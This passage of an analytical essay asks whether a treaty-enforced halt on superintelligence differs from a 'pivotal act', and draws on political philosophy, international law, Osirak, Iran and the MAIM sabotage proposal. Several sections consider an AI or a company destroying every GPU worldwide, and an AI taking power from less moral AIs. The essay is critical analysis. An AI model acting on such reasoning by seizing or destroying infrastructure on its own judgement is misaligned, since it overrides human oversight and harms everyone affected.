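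The third premise is more modest than it may sound, because it doesn't require the law to be just. A peasant who must hand over two thirds of the harvest suffers an injustice but knows how to avoid something worse. Yudkowsky also thinks a ban on ASI would be easy to obey, since hardly anyone wants to spend billions of dollars on smuggled chips and an illegal data centre. Under such a ban, Sam Altman would have to fear the same authorities as before and follow one more rule.

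The second and third premises are moral, while the fourth and fifth are about what would work. Both kinds count against a petrol bomb. Only the moral premises count against nanosystems that melted every GPU on Earth and kept melting new ones. These would be universal and reliable, but they would give the GPUs' owners no warning and no rule to obey.

A company could announce that from 1 January its AI would melt any cluster of more than 16 H100s and leave everything else alone. Its force would then be predictable, avoidable and from a single known source, yet most people would still say that the company had no authority to make rules for them. Yudkowsky's account of lawful force doesn't explain why they would be right.

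### Parliament against the king

One commenter on the essay made a similar criticism. They accepted that predictable punishment is better than vigilantes attacking whomever they think is bad, but saw no good argument that states do the first and everyone else does the second. They thought Parliament was justified in using force against King Charles I in the English Civil War of the 1640s because it was loyal to norms the king was breaking, not because of its position within the state. They also argued that a state can be the source of chaotic violence, especially if it wants to avoid being held to account.

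This example supports only part of what the commenter wanted. Charles had governed for eleven years without calling a Parliament and had raised money without its consent, so his rule had become less predictable. But Parliament was not a private body, and it soon broke known norms too. In December 1648 its own army expelled the members who wanted to keep negotiating with the king, and the remaining members set up the court that condemned him. The war shows that being the government isn't enough to make force lawful in Yudkowsky's sense. It does much less to justify force by an AI company, which has no ancient claim to make laws for anyone.

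A commenter living in Russia gave a more current example. They had followed Yudkowsky's argument but found it unintuitive, and later realised that this was because of where they lived. They wrote that Russian laws are often so broad that everybody breaks them, which lets officials punish anyone they like and call it the rule of law. People can't avoid this force by obeying the law, even though it comes from the state. The commenter still thought a ban on ASI might work there, because the government had recently ordered IT companies to block customers who used VPNs (software that gets around censorship), and the companies had started to comply. So a halt could be effective even in a country where the law protects almost nobody.

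Yudkowsky limited his claim to well-functioning states, so neither example refutes him. But they do mean that the particular rules have to be examined, and MIRI's draft treaty meets his standard only in part. The owner of a data centre can count its chips and know whether it is over the limit. The research bans are vaguer, and a scientist might not learn that a method was illegal until an official ruled on it. The Director-General could also change the training limits while a run was under way. The worst feature by Yudkowsky's standard is that any party may attack on its own judgement, which makes every member with the means a possible attacker. Ordinary enforcement by a company's own government would mostly be the kind of force he defends, but a foreign airstrike would be much less so.

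### Where the right to use force might come from

Philosophers have long tried to explain why some bodies may make rules and others may not. They distinguish the power to make people obey from legitimacy, the moral right to make and enforce rules.

Discussions of this question usually start with the German sociologist Max Weber, who defined a state in his 1919 lecture "Politics as a Vocation" as a community that successfully claims a monopoly on the legitimate use of physical force within a territory. Other people may use force only as far as the state allows. By "legitimate" he meant that people generally accept the state's claim, whether from custom, devotion to a leader or belief in its laws, not that they are right to accept it. By this definition, police who close an illegal data centre are using the state's force, and a company that melts the same data centre isn't, unless the state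 has licensed it. The definition doesn't tell us whether either of them should do it, but it does point to a difficulty with a worldwide halt. No one has such a monopoly over the whole Earth, so the halt would have to combine the separate monopolies of nearly two hundred states.

John Locke's answer, in his *Second Treatise of Government* (1689), was that people are naturally free and become subject to a government only by consenting to it. Few people consent explicitly, so Locke added that anyone who owns land in a country, or even travels on its roads, has tacitly consented to its laws. David Hume replied in 1748 that a poor peasant who speaks no foreign language can't really choose to leave. He compared the peasant to a man carried onto a ship in his sleep, who doesn't accept the captain's authority merely by not jumping into the sea.

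Hume's objection to tacit consent is unusually strong against a worldwide halt. If one country banned large training runs, many AI engineers, unlike Hume's poor peasants, could move to another. A global halt is meant to remove that option. If living somewhere counts as consent only when people could live under different rules elsewhere, then the more effective the halt is, the less its supporters can appeal to tacit consent.

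Commenters on Yudkowsky's essay had similar trouble with the American Revolution. One pointed out that the British hadn't consented to it either, and that if people could become sovereign by declaring it, anyone could escape any law. Another wondered whether the Crown stopped being legitimate as soon as a rebellion could succeed. Success can't be enough for legitimacy, because a company whose AI had melted every GPU would then become legitimate by winning. A third commenter answered that the colonists carefully claimed specific rights under English law because they wanted rights such as property to survive the war.

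On democratic accounts, a law can bind people who haven't each consented to it. People disagree about what the law should be but have to live under the same one, and an equal say in making it treats them as equals. Those who lose a vote then have a reason to obey even if nobody has persuaded them. Thomas Christiano, an American political philosopher, defends a view of this kind. On this view, an elected legislature that banned large training runs would have a claim on the obedience of AI developers who voted against it. A council of the United States and China would have a much weaker claim on a developer in France or Brazil, who has no vote in either country, and China doesn't hold competitive national elections. Yudkowsky mentions surveys in which most people think superintelligence is a terrible idea, which helps his cause, but people who answer a survey can't dismiss the officials who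 later act on it.

In *The Morality of Freedom* (1986), the legal philosopher Joseph Raz set out a "service conception" of authority, in which authority should serve the people under it. On this view, an authority is normally legitimate if following its directives would help people act on the reasons they already have better than following their own judgement would. For example, a patient who wants to recover will often do better by taking the prescribed dose than by working one out. A patient who accepts the doctor's instruction follows it in place of their own calculation, rather than weighing it alongside other considerations.

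Raz's view suits a halt quite well. AI developers have a strong reason to avoid killing everyone, but they also gain a great deal from being optimistic about the risk. An agency with no incentive to be optimistic might judge dangerous training runs better than they do, in which case they should obey it even though it will sometimes be wrong. But someone would have to show that the agency does judge better, and MIRI says that many of the numbers in its own draft are guesses. Raz also accepted that people should decide some matters for themselves even if they decide less well, and whether humanity should ever build ASI could be one of those matters.

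Raz's main condition for legitimate authority doesn't require votes or a government. The staff of an AI company would seem to satisfy it if they understood the danger better than anyone else. Raz also thought that a legitimate authority needs the actual power to settle the matter, but a company with an AGI might have that too.

### Huemer's vigilante and his lifeboat

The American philosopher Michael Huemer rejects the special status of governments altogether. In *The Problem of Political Authority* (2013), he imagines a village with a vandalism problem. One resident starts catching vandals at gunpoint and locking them in his basement, then demands that his neighbours pay for the service and threatens to lock them up if they refuse. Most people would call this kidnapping and extortion, even though the man is doing what police and tax collectors do. Huemer argues that neither consent nor majority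 voting explains why officials should be allowed to do it, and concludes that officials may not do anything that would be wrong for a private person.

Huemer's argument is the best philosophical support for the claim that a halt is a pivotal act in disguise. If he is right, a critic who thinks a company has no right to destroy other people's chips can't drop that objection just because a government would do it instead.

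But Huemer's view allows some uses of force, even by private people. He describes a lifeboat that will sink unless most of the passengers bail. They refuse, so one passenger draws a gun and makes them do it. Huemer thinks this is justified, but the passenger may use no more force than the emergency needs and doesn't gain the right to give orders about anything else. If AI developers were about to kill everyone, the same reasoning could justify closing their data centres, whoever did it. Huemer's view is therefore at least as useful to a company planning a pivotal act as to a critic of the treaty.

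Much then depends on how certain a danger must be before someone may use force to stop it. Everyone in the lifeboat can see the danger, whereas the danger from ASI is a forecast. One commenter on Yudkowsky's essay compared acting on that forecast to *Minority Report*, a story in which police arrest people for murders they haven't yet committed. The comparison is a little unfair, since governments often ban dangerous activities before anyone gets hurt, but they usually do so through general rules and without airstrikes.

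### One act with three authors

Suppose that an AI destroys every GPU in the world and, to leave foreign countries aside for now, that all the GPUs are in one democratic country. This could happen in three ways, with the same machines destroyed and the same damage done in each. In the first case, a company gives the order. In the second, a secret government programme gives it. In the third, the AI carries out a published statute, which the legislature has passed with six months' notice, and which courts can review and a later legislature can repeal.

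| Question | Company | Secret programme | Published statute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Could owners predict the force and avoid it? | No | No | Yes, by handing in their chips |
| Is it state force, as Weber defined it? | No, unless the state licensed it | Yes, if the officials really act for the state | Yes |
| Did the owners consent? | No | No | Only tacitly, if living there counts |
| Did citizens have an equal say? | No | Hardly, since they couldn't discuss it | Yes, through their representatives |
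| Would obeying help owners act on their own reasons, as Raz requires? | They have no directive to obey | They have no directive to obey | Yes, if the legislature judges the danger better than they do |
| Would Huemer allow it? | Only in an emergency with no gentler remedy | Only in an emergency with no gentler remedy | Only in an emergency with no gentler remedy, though notice makes it gentler |

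The secret programme resembles the company's act more than it resembles the statute. Being part of a government clearly helps it only under Weber's definition, which classifies force without justifying it. Anyone who objects to the company's act because nobody warned the owners or asked the public should object to the secret programme for the same reasons. Democracies do give their intelligence services a legal basis and have legislative committees oversee them, which strengthens the case for the programme somewhat, but a general permission to keep secrets is a very weak justification for destroying an entire industry.

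The statute is better than private force only if its safeguards work. Courts would have to hear the owners before the AI melted their chips, because a later ruling could compensate them but not undo the loss. Repealing the statute would also have to stop the AI. If the nanosystems went on melting new GPUs after repeal, the country would no longer be governing itself in this respect. Passing a law also doesn't make an AI any better aligned, so a sensible legislature would send inspectors instead of an AI.

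Most of what MIRI proposes for member countries is close to the statute, at least where those countries have elections and independent courts. The text is public and the penalties would come from national law. Military action under Article XII is harder to classify. Everyone would know in advance that such attacks were possible, but a government could choose the target using secret intelligence, and the target's owner might not learn of the decision until the attack. The council would review the attack afterwards, when the owner could at best hope for compensation.

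### The attack on Altman's home

The attack that prompted Yudkowsky's essay was an act of private force, not the enforcement of a published statute. Police say the suspect threw a Molotov cocktail at Altman's home on 10 April 2026, then went to OpenAI's headquarters and threatened to burn it down. According to OPB's *Man accused in Molotov cocktail attack of OpenAI CEO's home* (2026), the attack injured nobody. State prosecutors charged him with two counts of attempted murder, for Altman and a security guard, and he also faces federal charges. On 8 July a judge set a date for his preliminary hearing, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *Man accused of throwing Molotov cocktail at OpenAI CEO's SF home* (2026).

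Campaigners against AI condemned the attack on the OpenAI CEO's home. Newsmax's *Attempted Murder Charge in Attack on OpenAI CEO Home* (2026) reports that one of their groups, PauseAI, said the suspect had no role in the organization but had posted about 34 messages on its online forum. PauseAI said none of the messages explicitly called for violence.

Yudkowsky argued that such violence would not work, just as killing puppies would not cure a child's cancer, however desperate the parent. He also pointed out that some supporters of faster AI development were taunting their opponents for not being violent. He said these supporters would be unlikely to do this if they thought violence would hurt their own side.

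One commenter thought the puppies were a poor comparison, because nobody thinks that puppies cause cancer. The attacker more likely believed that Altman was driving the race and that removing him would gain time. Another commenter suggested that the attacker wanted to show how strongly he believed in the danger. The document that police say they found on him fits this second explanation. Henrys, in *Man charged with attempted murder after Molotov cocktail thrown at home*, quotes it as saying that he had to "lead by example" to show that he was sincere. Arguing that the attack couldn't stop AI would do little to dissuade someone with that motive.

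The evidence that violence fails is also weaker than Yudkowsky suggests. He says that, statistically, nonviolent movements succeed more often, especially in countries with functioning police. A commenter who had reviewed the research on protests was 90% confident that peaceful ones work and 80% confident that violent ones don't, but gave only a 40% chance that violence backfires. Others doubted even these estimates, because successful groups tend to hide their violence afterwards and few researchers want to publish findings in favour of it. The estimates are about protests in general. One arson attack on an executive would probably still be useless, and we don't need better statistics to know that it was wrong.

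Yudkowsky explains why he argued this way. He could have said that people who fear extinction may have morals, but he expected some readers to find this unconvincing, whereas "It would not work" is an answer for everyone. Because he chose this argument for a hostile audience, it doesn't show that he has no other objection to murder, and he had given another one eighteen years earlier.

### Corrupted hardware

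When readers asked about terrorism that worked, Yudkowsky replied with a link to *Ends Don't Justify Means (Among Humans)*, which he published in October 2008. It starts from a theory about evolution. People who overthrow a leader often sincerely believe that they will rule better, then use their power to benefit themselves. Because this helped our ancestors have children, we inherited both the belief and the corruption that follows. He calls this running on corrupted hardware. The feeling that seizing power is right for everybody is therefore poor evidence that it is.

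His remedy is a rule against cheating to seize power for the good of the tribe, even when doing so seems certain to benefit it. He has a similar rule against murder. He thinks people should follow these rules because those who do get better results than those who weigh each case separately, not because the rules are basic moral truths. He thinks a well-designed AI without our weaknesses wouldn't need them, and he would accept its decision to kill one innocent person if this were the only way to save five.

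Six days later, in *Ethical Injunctions*, Yudkowsky added a second reason: some actions usually go well but occasionally end in a disaster that nobody had accounted for. He argued that recalculating to include this risk and one's own corruption doesn't solve the problem, because the same unreliable brain does the new calculation. He also observed that people who think they have outgrown their ethics almost always argue for less strictness.

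Together these posts contain a better argument against an AI-enabled pivotal act than anything in the 2026 essay, and the argument doesn't depend on the act failing. A founder who decides that they must take control of the world's chips to save humanity has reached the kind of conclusion Yudkowsky told people to distrust. Sending an untested AI to attack hardware in every country could also go wrong in ways nobody had considered.

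This is hard to reconcile with his case for a pivotal act in *AGI Ruin*. Whoever kept melting new GPUs would have a great deal of power, because they would be deciding what every company and country may build. That weakens the possible defense that melting GPUs and doing nothing else isn't seizing power. The exception for AIs doesn't help if people give the order, and if the AI decides for itself, people still have to judge beforehand that it deserves their trust. A commenter on the 2008 post suggested that the exception might lead to the same problem, with a truly enlightened AI forced to take power to keep it from less moral AIs, just like the young revolutionary in Yudkowsky's theory.

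### How firm the limit is

Yudkowsky has never claimed that his rules are absolute. In *Ethical Injunctions* he wrote that he couldn't trust any rule to hold in every possible situation, and he gave a difficult example. During the Second World War, Norwegian saboteurs boarded a civilian ferry, the *Hydro*, to destroy a shipment of heavy water that Germany wanted for its nuclear research. A watchman found them, believed their story that they were escaping the Gestapo, and let them stay. Their leader, Knut Haukelid, considered warning him but decided this might endanger the mission, so he thanked the man and shook his hand. Eighteen people died when the ferry sank. Yudkowsky thinks Germany very likely wouldn't have built a bomb anyway, but he can't criticize what Haukelid did.

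The sinking of the *Hydro* resembles melting the GPUs much more than a petrol bomb attack does. The saboteurs destroyed equipment to prevent a terrible weapon, and accepted the deaths of bystanders because of a forecast that was probably wrong. But they were soldiers under Allied command in a war against an occupying power, so in the test with three authors they belong with the secret programme, not the company. Yudkowsky went further in 2023, when he answered critics of his TIME essay. He said that lawful force isn't always right or unlawful force always wrong, and that one could make a case for John Brown, who led an armed raid against American slavery without any government's authority. Yudkowsky therefore has a strong presumption against private force, with rare exceptions that he hasn't defined.

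A commenter on the 2026 essay asked what people should do when the law refuses to act, given that technology companies have enormous resources for lobbying. The commenter also asked whether any fundamental principle makes violence by anyone except the state always wrong. One reply was that Yudkowsky's answer to the first question would be extinction, hopefully with some dignity. Another was that anyone who tried to stop AI by force would have to defeat the American and Chinese militaries, which is much harder than winning a vote. That is true of people with petrol bombs but might not be true of a company with a superhuman AI, so the practical argument again fails to rule out a pivotal act.

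Someone who wants a principle that still holds there has three options. The first is to say that killing innocent people is always wrong, even if the result is extinction. Many philosophers find this too strict and prefer the second option, which is to allow exceptions when enough lives are at stake. But human extinction exceeds any reasonable threshold, so this rule wouldn't restrain anyone who was sure that extinction was coming. The third option is to question how sure that person can be, as Yudkowsky did in 2008. This seems the most promising, because it applies most strongly to people who feel certain that only they can save the world.

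It also gives a better reason for preferring law than the essay's point about predictability. Presidents and generals have the same corrupted hardware as founders of AI companies, and usually more power. Votes, courts and published rules are useful because they require anyone who wants to use force to convince somebody else first. MIRI's draft keeps this protection for ordinary enforcement but largely removes it in emergencies.

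### The same aim by another method

The disguise claim is mostly correct as a historical claim that advocates of a halt have kept their aim and changed only their method. MIRI's stated reasons for turning to treaties were practical, and Yudkowsky described his own change similarly in 2023. He wrote that he had spent twenty years looking for alternatives to a treaty like this mainly because he didn't think it was really available, though he also called it horrible.

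If these were the only reasons, they could also justify going back. Suppose negotiations failed for good and somebody built an AI that seemed safe enough to use for melting the GPUs. Nothing in MIRI's strategy update or Yudkowsky's 2023 remarks would give its owners a reason to refrain. His 2026 essay might, since an attack without warning is the kind of force he says people are right to fear. Outsiders can't easily tell whether this is a new principle or a new argument for a plan he had already chosen.

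Either way, the answer matters more for deciding how far to trust Yudkowsky and MIRI than for deciding whether to support a treaty. Governments, not MIRI, would control the inspectors and aircraft used to enforce the halt, and they would have their own motives. People worried about hidden intentions should probably pay more attention to those motives.

### A plan that governments can refuse

The weakest part of the claim is the word "disguise", which suggests that the advocates are hiding something. The TIME essay named the airstrike and the risk of nuclear retaliation, and the draft treaty lists the kinds of attack that members could make. In *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction*, Yudkowsky gives two reasons for being so blunt. A treaty that nobody is prepared to enforce isn't a real treaty, and a government such as North Korea's can't avoid an attack if nobody has told it clearly what would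 cause one.

People have also been able to argue about Yudkowsky's plan and correct him only because he made it public. He complains that opponents invented a quotation in which he proposed "nuking" data centres. A commenter replied that the quotation had some basis, because in a 2023 podcast he had imagined a treaty under which the United States and China would both use nuclear weapons against Russia if it built too large a GPU cluster. Others pointed out that Yudkowsky had been speaking off the cuff and had since taken it back, and the commenter edited the criticism.

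Pivotal acts have usually been harder to examine than a treaty would be. For example, Yudkowsky didn't name the more manageable act he mentioned to Richard Ngo. A company that intended to carry one out would have even more reason to keep quiet, since its competitors could prepare and its government could arrest the staff. A treaty can't be kept secret like this, because many officials have to read it, argue about it and persuade their own legislatures, and any government can decide that it is a bad idea. This removes much of what Critch feared from planning a pivotal act, such as employees having to hide their intentions from everyone they work with.

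Openness would give fair warning and a chance to object to a government that refused to sign, but the signatories could still enforce the ban against that government without its agreement and without giving it a vote.

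## Using force against countries that have not agreed

Suppose a hundred countries have joined MIRI's treaty and some of them bomb a data centre in a country that refused. That country's government never accepted the limits that the data centre broke, had no vote for the council that set them, and can't bring a complaint to the council. To the people living there, outsiders have destroyed something valuable because they trusted their own judgement about AI. Critch imagined a company doing much the same thing and objected to it.

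Attacking a country that has not agreed to the halt is the hardest case for anyone who denies that the halt is a pivotal act in disguise. A published statute gets some of its authority from the citizens who elect the legislature, but the citizens of a country outside the agreement elect none of the governments that would attack them. Any justification for the attack has to come from international law or from the danger posed by AI development.

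### A treaty binds only those who accept it

Under Article 34 of the 1969 *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties*, a treaty creates no obligations or rights for a state that has not joined it unless that state consents. To take on an obligation, the state must expressly accept it in writing. According to *Article 34*, a chapter in a commentary on the convention, the rule rests on the sovereignty and independence of states but isn't absolute. The main exception is custom. A treaty rule can come to bind other states if governments generally follow it and regard it as law. This might eventually happen to a ban on ASI, but not in its first months.

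Threatening a country until it signed would not solve the problem. Under Article 52 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, a treaty is void if a state obtained it by a threat or use of force that the United Nations Charter forbids. Lawyers usually think trade sanctions don't count as force in this sense, so a coalition could still refuse to sell the country chips until it joined.

A non-party therefore can't violate the treaty in law, although MIRI's draft refers to non-parties doing so. The coalition has a better claim against a country that joined and later withdrew, because that country agreed in writing that it could still be attacked after withdrawing. To use force against a country that never joined, the coalition needs a right that would exist without any AI treaty.

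### With the Security Council and without it

Article 2(4) of the 1945 United Nations Charter forbids members to use or threaten force against another state's "territorial integrity or political independence". The Charter contains two relevant exceptions.

One legal basis for using force against a country that has not agreed to a halt is a decision by the UN Security Council. The Council must first determine, under Article 39 of the UN Charter, that something threatens the peace. It can then order measures such as cutting off trade and communications under Article 41. If it considers these inadequate, it can use air, sea or land forces under Article 42. Such a decision needs nine of the fifteen votes and no veto from a permanent member.

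A strike that the Security Council had authorised would be much easier to defend. Almost every country belongs to the UN, and under Article 25 members agree to accept and carry out the Council's decisions. So even a country that refused to sign the AI treaty has accepted the procedure used to authorise the strike, though not the strike itself. The Council could even impose the ban itself. In Resolution 1540, passed in 2004, it required every state to keep nuclear, chemical and biological weapons away from terrorists and other private groups, whatever treaties that state had signed. If it banned large training runs in the same way, hardly any country could claim to be exempt.

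But the five permanent members of the Security Council would be safe from such an attack, because each could veto it. These five countries are home to most of the world's leading AI companies. They could also veto attacks on their allies. In March 2024 Russia vetoed the renewal of the UN panel that monitored sanctions on North Korea, so its support for an airstrike there would be far from certain.

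The second exception is self-defence. Article 51 preserves this "inherent right" "if an armed attack occurs". The right lasts until the Council has acted, and states must immediately report their actions to the Council. The draft on the If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies website relies on this right. It argues that ASI anywhere would threaten every party, and that its speed and scale may make it necessary to act first.

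Training an AI isn't an armed attack in any ordinary sense, so this argument depends on reading Article 51 broadly. *Charter of the United Nations 1945*, a chapter in a book on self-defence, uses the negotiating records to argue that states meant to protect a right they already had, not to create a narrower one. That older right is usually traced to the *Caroline* incident of 1837, when British forces burned an American steamer for supplying Canadian rebels. The American secretary of state, Daniel Webster, replied that Britain had to show a need for self-defence that was "instant, overwhelming, leaving no choice of means, and no moment for deliberation".

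A coalition might meet Webster's test if a country were hours away from switching on a system that nearly every expert expected to be fatal. The coalition could hardly meet the test for a training run slightly over 10²⁴ FLOP, since people had already trained dozens of larger models without catastrophe. The draft addresses this by presuming that any unauthorised run over the limit aims at ASI. The parties can agree to presume this about each other, but their agreement doesn't make the danger imminent.

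Countries that sign a treaty halting AI development cannot use it to give themselves permission to attack countries that have not signed. Under Article 103 of the UN Charter, duties under the Charter prevail over duties under any other treaty. Article 53 forbids regional organisations to take enforcement action without the Security Council's authorisation, and it would be strange if a larger coalition did not need it too.

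MIRI's draft lets members skip the appeal to the Council in an emergency, and it could be stricter. A treaty on this scale would need the United States and China, and if both wanted to stop a country, the Council would be much less likely to deadlock than it is now. The coalition's best excuse for not going to the Council would then be that it takes too long, which is a weak excuse if the data centre took two years to build.

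### Osirak

On 7 June 1981, Israeli aircraft bombed Osirak, a nuclear reactor that Iraq was building near Baghdad. Israel argued that Iraq would have used the reactor to make nuclear weapons, and that destroying it beforehand was self-defence. MIRI's draft makes essentially the same argument about chips.

The UN Security Council's *Resolution 487* (1981), adopted twelve days later, strongly condemned Israel's attack on Iraq as a clear violation of the Charter and found that Iraq was entitled to redress. The UN Security Council's voting record shows that all fifteen members, including the United States, voted for it. The British representative said there had been no "instant or overwhelming necessity", so at least one government objected because the danger wasn't imminent, without ruling out ever acting first. The Council imposed no sanctions, so Israel faced few consequences for breaking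 the law.

The resolution also raises a problem that would apply to AI. Iraq had belonged to the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) since 1970, while Israel had never joined. Iraq had also accepted inspections by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which had found no fault with its compliance. The Council thought the attack seriously threatened the whole inspection system, presumably because a country gains less by letting inspectors in if its neighbours may bomb it anyway.

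The reactor never opened, but it is less clear whether the attack kept Iraq from building a bomb. The historian Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer argued in 2011 that it made Saddam Hussein more determined to get nuclear weapons and led him to start a secret programme. If she is right, the attack replaced a reactor that inspectors could see with a programme hidden from them.

### The countries that nobody bombed

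India, Pakistan and Israel never joined the NPT, and all three built nuclear weapons. North Korea joined, announced its withdrawal in 2003 and tested a weapon in 2006. Other governments condemned some of these programmes and imposed sanctions, but nobody bombed any of the four countries to stop them. A government deciding whether to join an AI treaty might reasonably notice that the countries whose nuclear sites foreign aircraft did bomb, Iraq, Syria and Iran, were all parties to the NPT.

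In *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction*, Yudkowsky cites the NPT as evidence that a treaty can control a dangerous technology without a world tyranny, and the example supports him. Some people in the 1940s and 1950s thought that only a global dictatorship could stop every country from getting the bomb, and they were wrong. But a few failures of the NPT were tolerable, because a country with fifty nuclear weapons doesn't automatically kill everyone. Yudkowsky thinks a single ASI probably would, and a note in the draft compares one to "a mass thermonuclear exchange". A halt would therefore have to avoid such failures. The NPT had four, so it is weak evidence that a halt could do this with as little coercion.

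### Iran since June 2025

The attacks on Iran are a more recent example of how bombing affects inspections. *متن گزارش «رافائل گروسی» به شورای حکام و شورای امنیت* (2026), the Iranian outlet Tabnak's Persian text of an IAEA report, describes the events. Iran was a party to the NPT, but on 12 June 2025 the IAEA's board found it in breach of its obligations for failing since 2019 to cooperate fully over undeclared nuclear material. Israel bombed Iran from 13 to 24 June, and the United States struck three nuclear sites on 22 June. The agency stopped its inspections when the attacks began and withdrew its inspectors at the end of the month for their safety. On 2 July Iran's president signed a law suspending cooperation with the agency.

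The two sides agreed in Cairo that September on how inspections could resume, but Iran declared the agreement dead on 20 November. Before the war, Iran had agreed to let inspectors into a new enrichment plant at Isfahan. It cancelled the visit after Israel attacked, according to The New Arab's *UN unable to inspect Iran nuclear sites after US-Israeli attacks*. The agency has never inspected the plant.

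Before the attacks, the IAEA calculated that Iran had about 440 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60%, a fairly short step from the 90% used in bombs. Since then, nobody outside Iran has been able to verify where it is. In a report of 13 November 2026, the agency called this "a matter of serious proliferation concern", according to Hürriyet Daily News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take 'steps' towards inspections*. In September the agency's board had referred Iran to the Security Council for the first time in twenty years. The report shows only that the agency can no longer tell whether Iran has made a weapon or diverted any uranium.

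A second, larger war began on 28 February 2026 and was still going on in mid-November. The New Arab puts the death toll at 8,000 or more. Iran has told the IAEA that inspections can't resume until the American military threat ends, according to JNS's *IAEA chief says Iran hasn't disclosed information on nuclear material* (2026). JNS also reports that the head of Iran's nuclear agency wants the IAEA to condemn the attacks first, and says Iran built some sites underground to protect them from bombing, not to hide them.

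Supporters of the strikes can reply that Iran was already obstructing inspectors and that the damage may have delayed a bomb by years, and both claims could be true. But the strikes created a problem that MIRI's plan would also face. If the country under attack expels the inspectors, the international agency can't certify that the forbidden work has ended, which is one of the draft's conditions for stopping an attack. Unless the country openly gave up its chips, the attackers would then decide for themselves when the threat had passed.

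AI development might be somewhat easier to set back with airstrikes than uranium enrichment. Advanced chips come from a few factories, and a country cut off from those factories couldn't easily replace thousands of destroyed chips. But software is much easier to save than uranium, because engineers could copy a partly trained model and the methods behind it onto a few drives before the attack.

### A threat to people outside the treaty

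When critics attacked Yudkowsky's TIME essay, some of his defenders said that he was only describing how governments enforce treaties. One reply was that governments rarely enforce treaties by bombing. If a country breaks a trade agreement, the others usually impose sanctions or stop honoring it themselves. They are even less likely to bomb a country that never signed.

One critic asked readers to imagine that Xi Jinping, convinced that AI was dangerous, threatened to bomb Silicon Valley's data centres unless the United States banned AI research within six months. The critic put the chance that Washington would comply at under 1%, because it would suspect a bluff and fear that giving in would invite more ultimatums. It would probably hide its data centres and speed up its research, with less attention to safety, in the hope that AI could defend it. The critic argued that a nuclear power outside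 the treaty would see an ultimatum from a coalition in much the same way.

The comparison somewhat underrates a coalition. A hundred governments can cut off chips, money and internet connections in a way that China alone couldn't, and a threat they all back is harder to dismiss as one country's bid for advantage. But the comparison does show how the threat would look to the country receiving it. Ugandans would hardly regard it as law enforcement if, in the same critic's example, foreign powers bombed their country under a treaty it had never signed because it was building an AI to find a cure for a local disease.

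The critic also objects that a hostile AI could exploit the policy by fabricating evidence of a data centre in Russia and letting the coalition start a nuclear war. Governments have acted on bad intelligence before, as the United States and Britain did when they invaded Iraq in 2003 over weapons that didn't exist.

Yudkowsky gives the example of North Korea, which he says is believed to have around fifty nuclear bombs. If North Korea stole chips and built an unmonitored data centre, he would want diplomats to tell it sincerely that it was terrifying the United States and China, and to warn it, "Shut down your datacenter or it will be destroyed by conventional weapons." He doubts that North Korea would answer an attack with nuclear weapons, since that would end badly for it. But he doesn't think the risk of nuclear retaliation should make other countries let it endanger all life on Earth.

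He argues that clear warnings make such an attack less likely. On one historical view, Hitler invaded Poland in 1939 partly because he read Britain's warnings himself, without diplomats to interpret them, and took their polite wording for weakness. Saddam Hussein seems to have similarly misjudged the American response before he invaded Kuwait in 1990. In both cases, a blunter message might have prevented a war.

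This is a good argument for being clear once the coalition has decided to use force, but it doesn't give the coalition the right to make the threat. Article 2(4) bans threats of force as well as force, and in 1996 the International Court of Justice advised that a threat is unlawful if carrying it out would be. Hitler and Hussein were also about to invade other countries, so those who warned them were defending a right that almost everyone recognised, whereas North Korea would be putting up a building on its own land. Other governments have warned North Korea quite clearly about its nuclear weapons for decades, but it built them anyway and nobody attacked.

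### Sabotage without a treaty

States might stop one another from building ASI without any agreement. *Superintelligence Strategy* (March 2025) proposes this. It was written by Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google, and Alexandr Wang, then the head of the data company Scale AI. They call the idea Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), by analogy with the mutual assured destruction that deters nuclear war.

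*Superintelligence Strategy*, by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, argues that states have good reason to sabotage a rival's race toward superintelligence. The rival may be able to dominate them if it keeps control of the AI, and they may die with everyone else if it loses control. They could begin by spying on the project, then covertly interfere with the training, then launch cyberattacks on the data centre or its power supply, and finally bomb the data centre. A state that expects this has much less reason to race. To keep such a conflict from spreading, the paper suggests that states make the steps of escalation clear and build data centres away from cities.

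Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang think this already roughly describes relations between the great powers. They are sceptical of a moratorium, partly because militaries want the capabilities it would ban and partly because nobody has a good way to verify it. MIRI's inspection system is an attempt to solve the verification problem.

MAIM has one moral advantage over MIRI's treaty, which is that the threat is mutual, at least among countries able to carry it out. The United States would face the same danger as China. MAIM also targets bids for dominance rather than every training run above a fixed size, so it would probably not threaten Uganda's medical AI. And its first steps needn't kill anyone. The Stuxnet computer worm damaged Iranian centrifuges before its discovery in 2010, and no war followed.

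In other respects MAIM is closer to a pivotal act than the treaty is. Each state decides for itself when a rival has gone too far and does not have to publish a limit, admit inspectors first or justify itself to a council afterwards. Secret sabotage also gives the target no chance to comply. Someone who objects to the treaty because it lets one government attack another on its own judgement should object to MAIM at least as much. The best argument for preferring MAIM is that states will act this way anyway, and MIRI defends its own article on force with a version of the same argument.

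### When striking first could be just

Philosophers usually distinguish pre-emptive war, which responds to an attack that is about to happen, from preventive war, which responds to a danger that might develop later. Most accept some pre-emptive wars but are much more suspicious of preventive ones.

In *Just and Unjust Wars* (1977), the American philosopher Michael Walzer argues that a state may strike first if an enemy clearly intends to injure it, is actively preparing to do so, and would become much more dangerous if the state waited. A country building ASI could, in a sense, meet the last two conditions without intending to injure anyone. Its leaders would probably want to get rich or cure diseases, and they would die too if the project went wrong.

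Jeff McMahan, another American philosopher, thinks intention matters less. In *Killing in War* (2009), he argues that people responsible for an unjust threat can lose their protection against defensive force, even if they mean no harm. On this view, officials who knowingly risked everyone's lives would have little reason to complain if somebody destroyed their data centre. But its cleaners could complain, as could the people of Seoul or Tokyo if North Korea retaliated against them, because they did nothing to cause the danger. Such people would make up nearly all the dead in the war that Yudkowsky was willing to risk.

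A general rule allowing preventive war would also be a problem because, as the philosopher David Luban pointed out in 2004, a state's rivals could use it too, and each of two hostile countries can usually make a plausible case that the other will be a threat later. A rule limited to ASI would be narrower, but any government that wanted to bomb a neighbour's data centres for unrelated reasons would still be tempted to invoke it, because the evidence would mostly be secret.

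### The arithmetic of a strike

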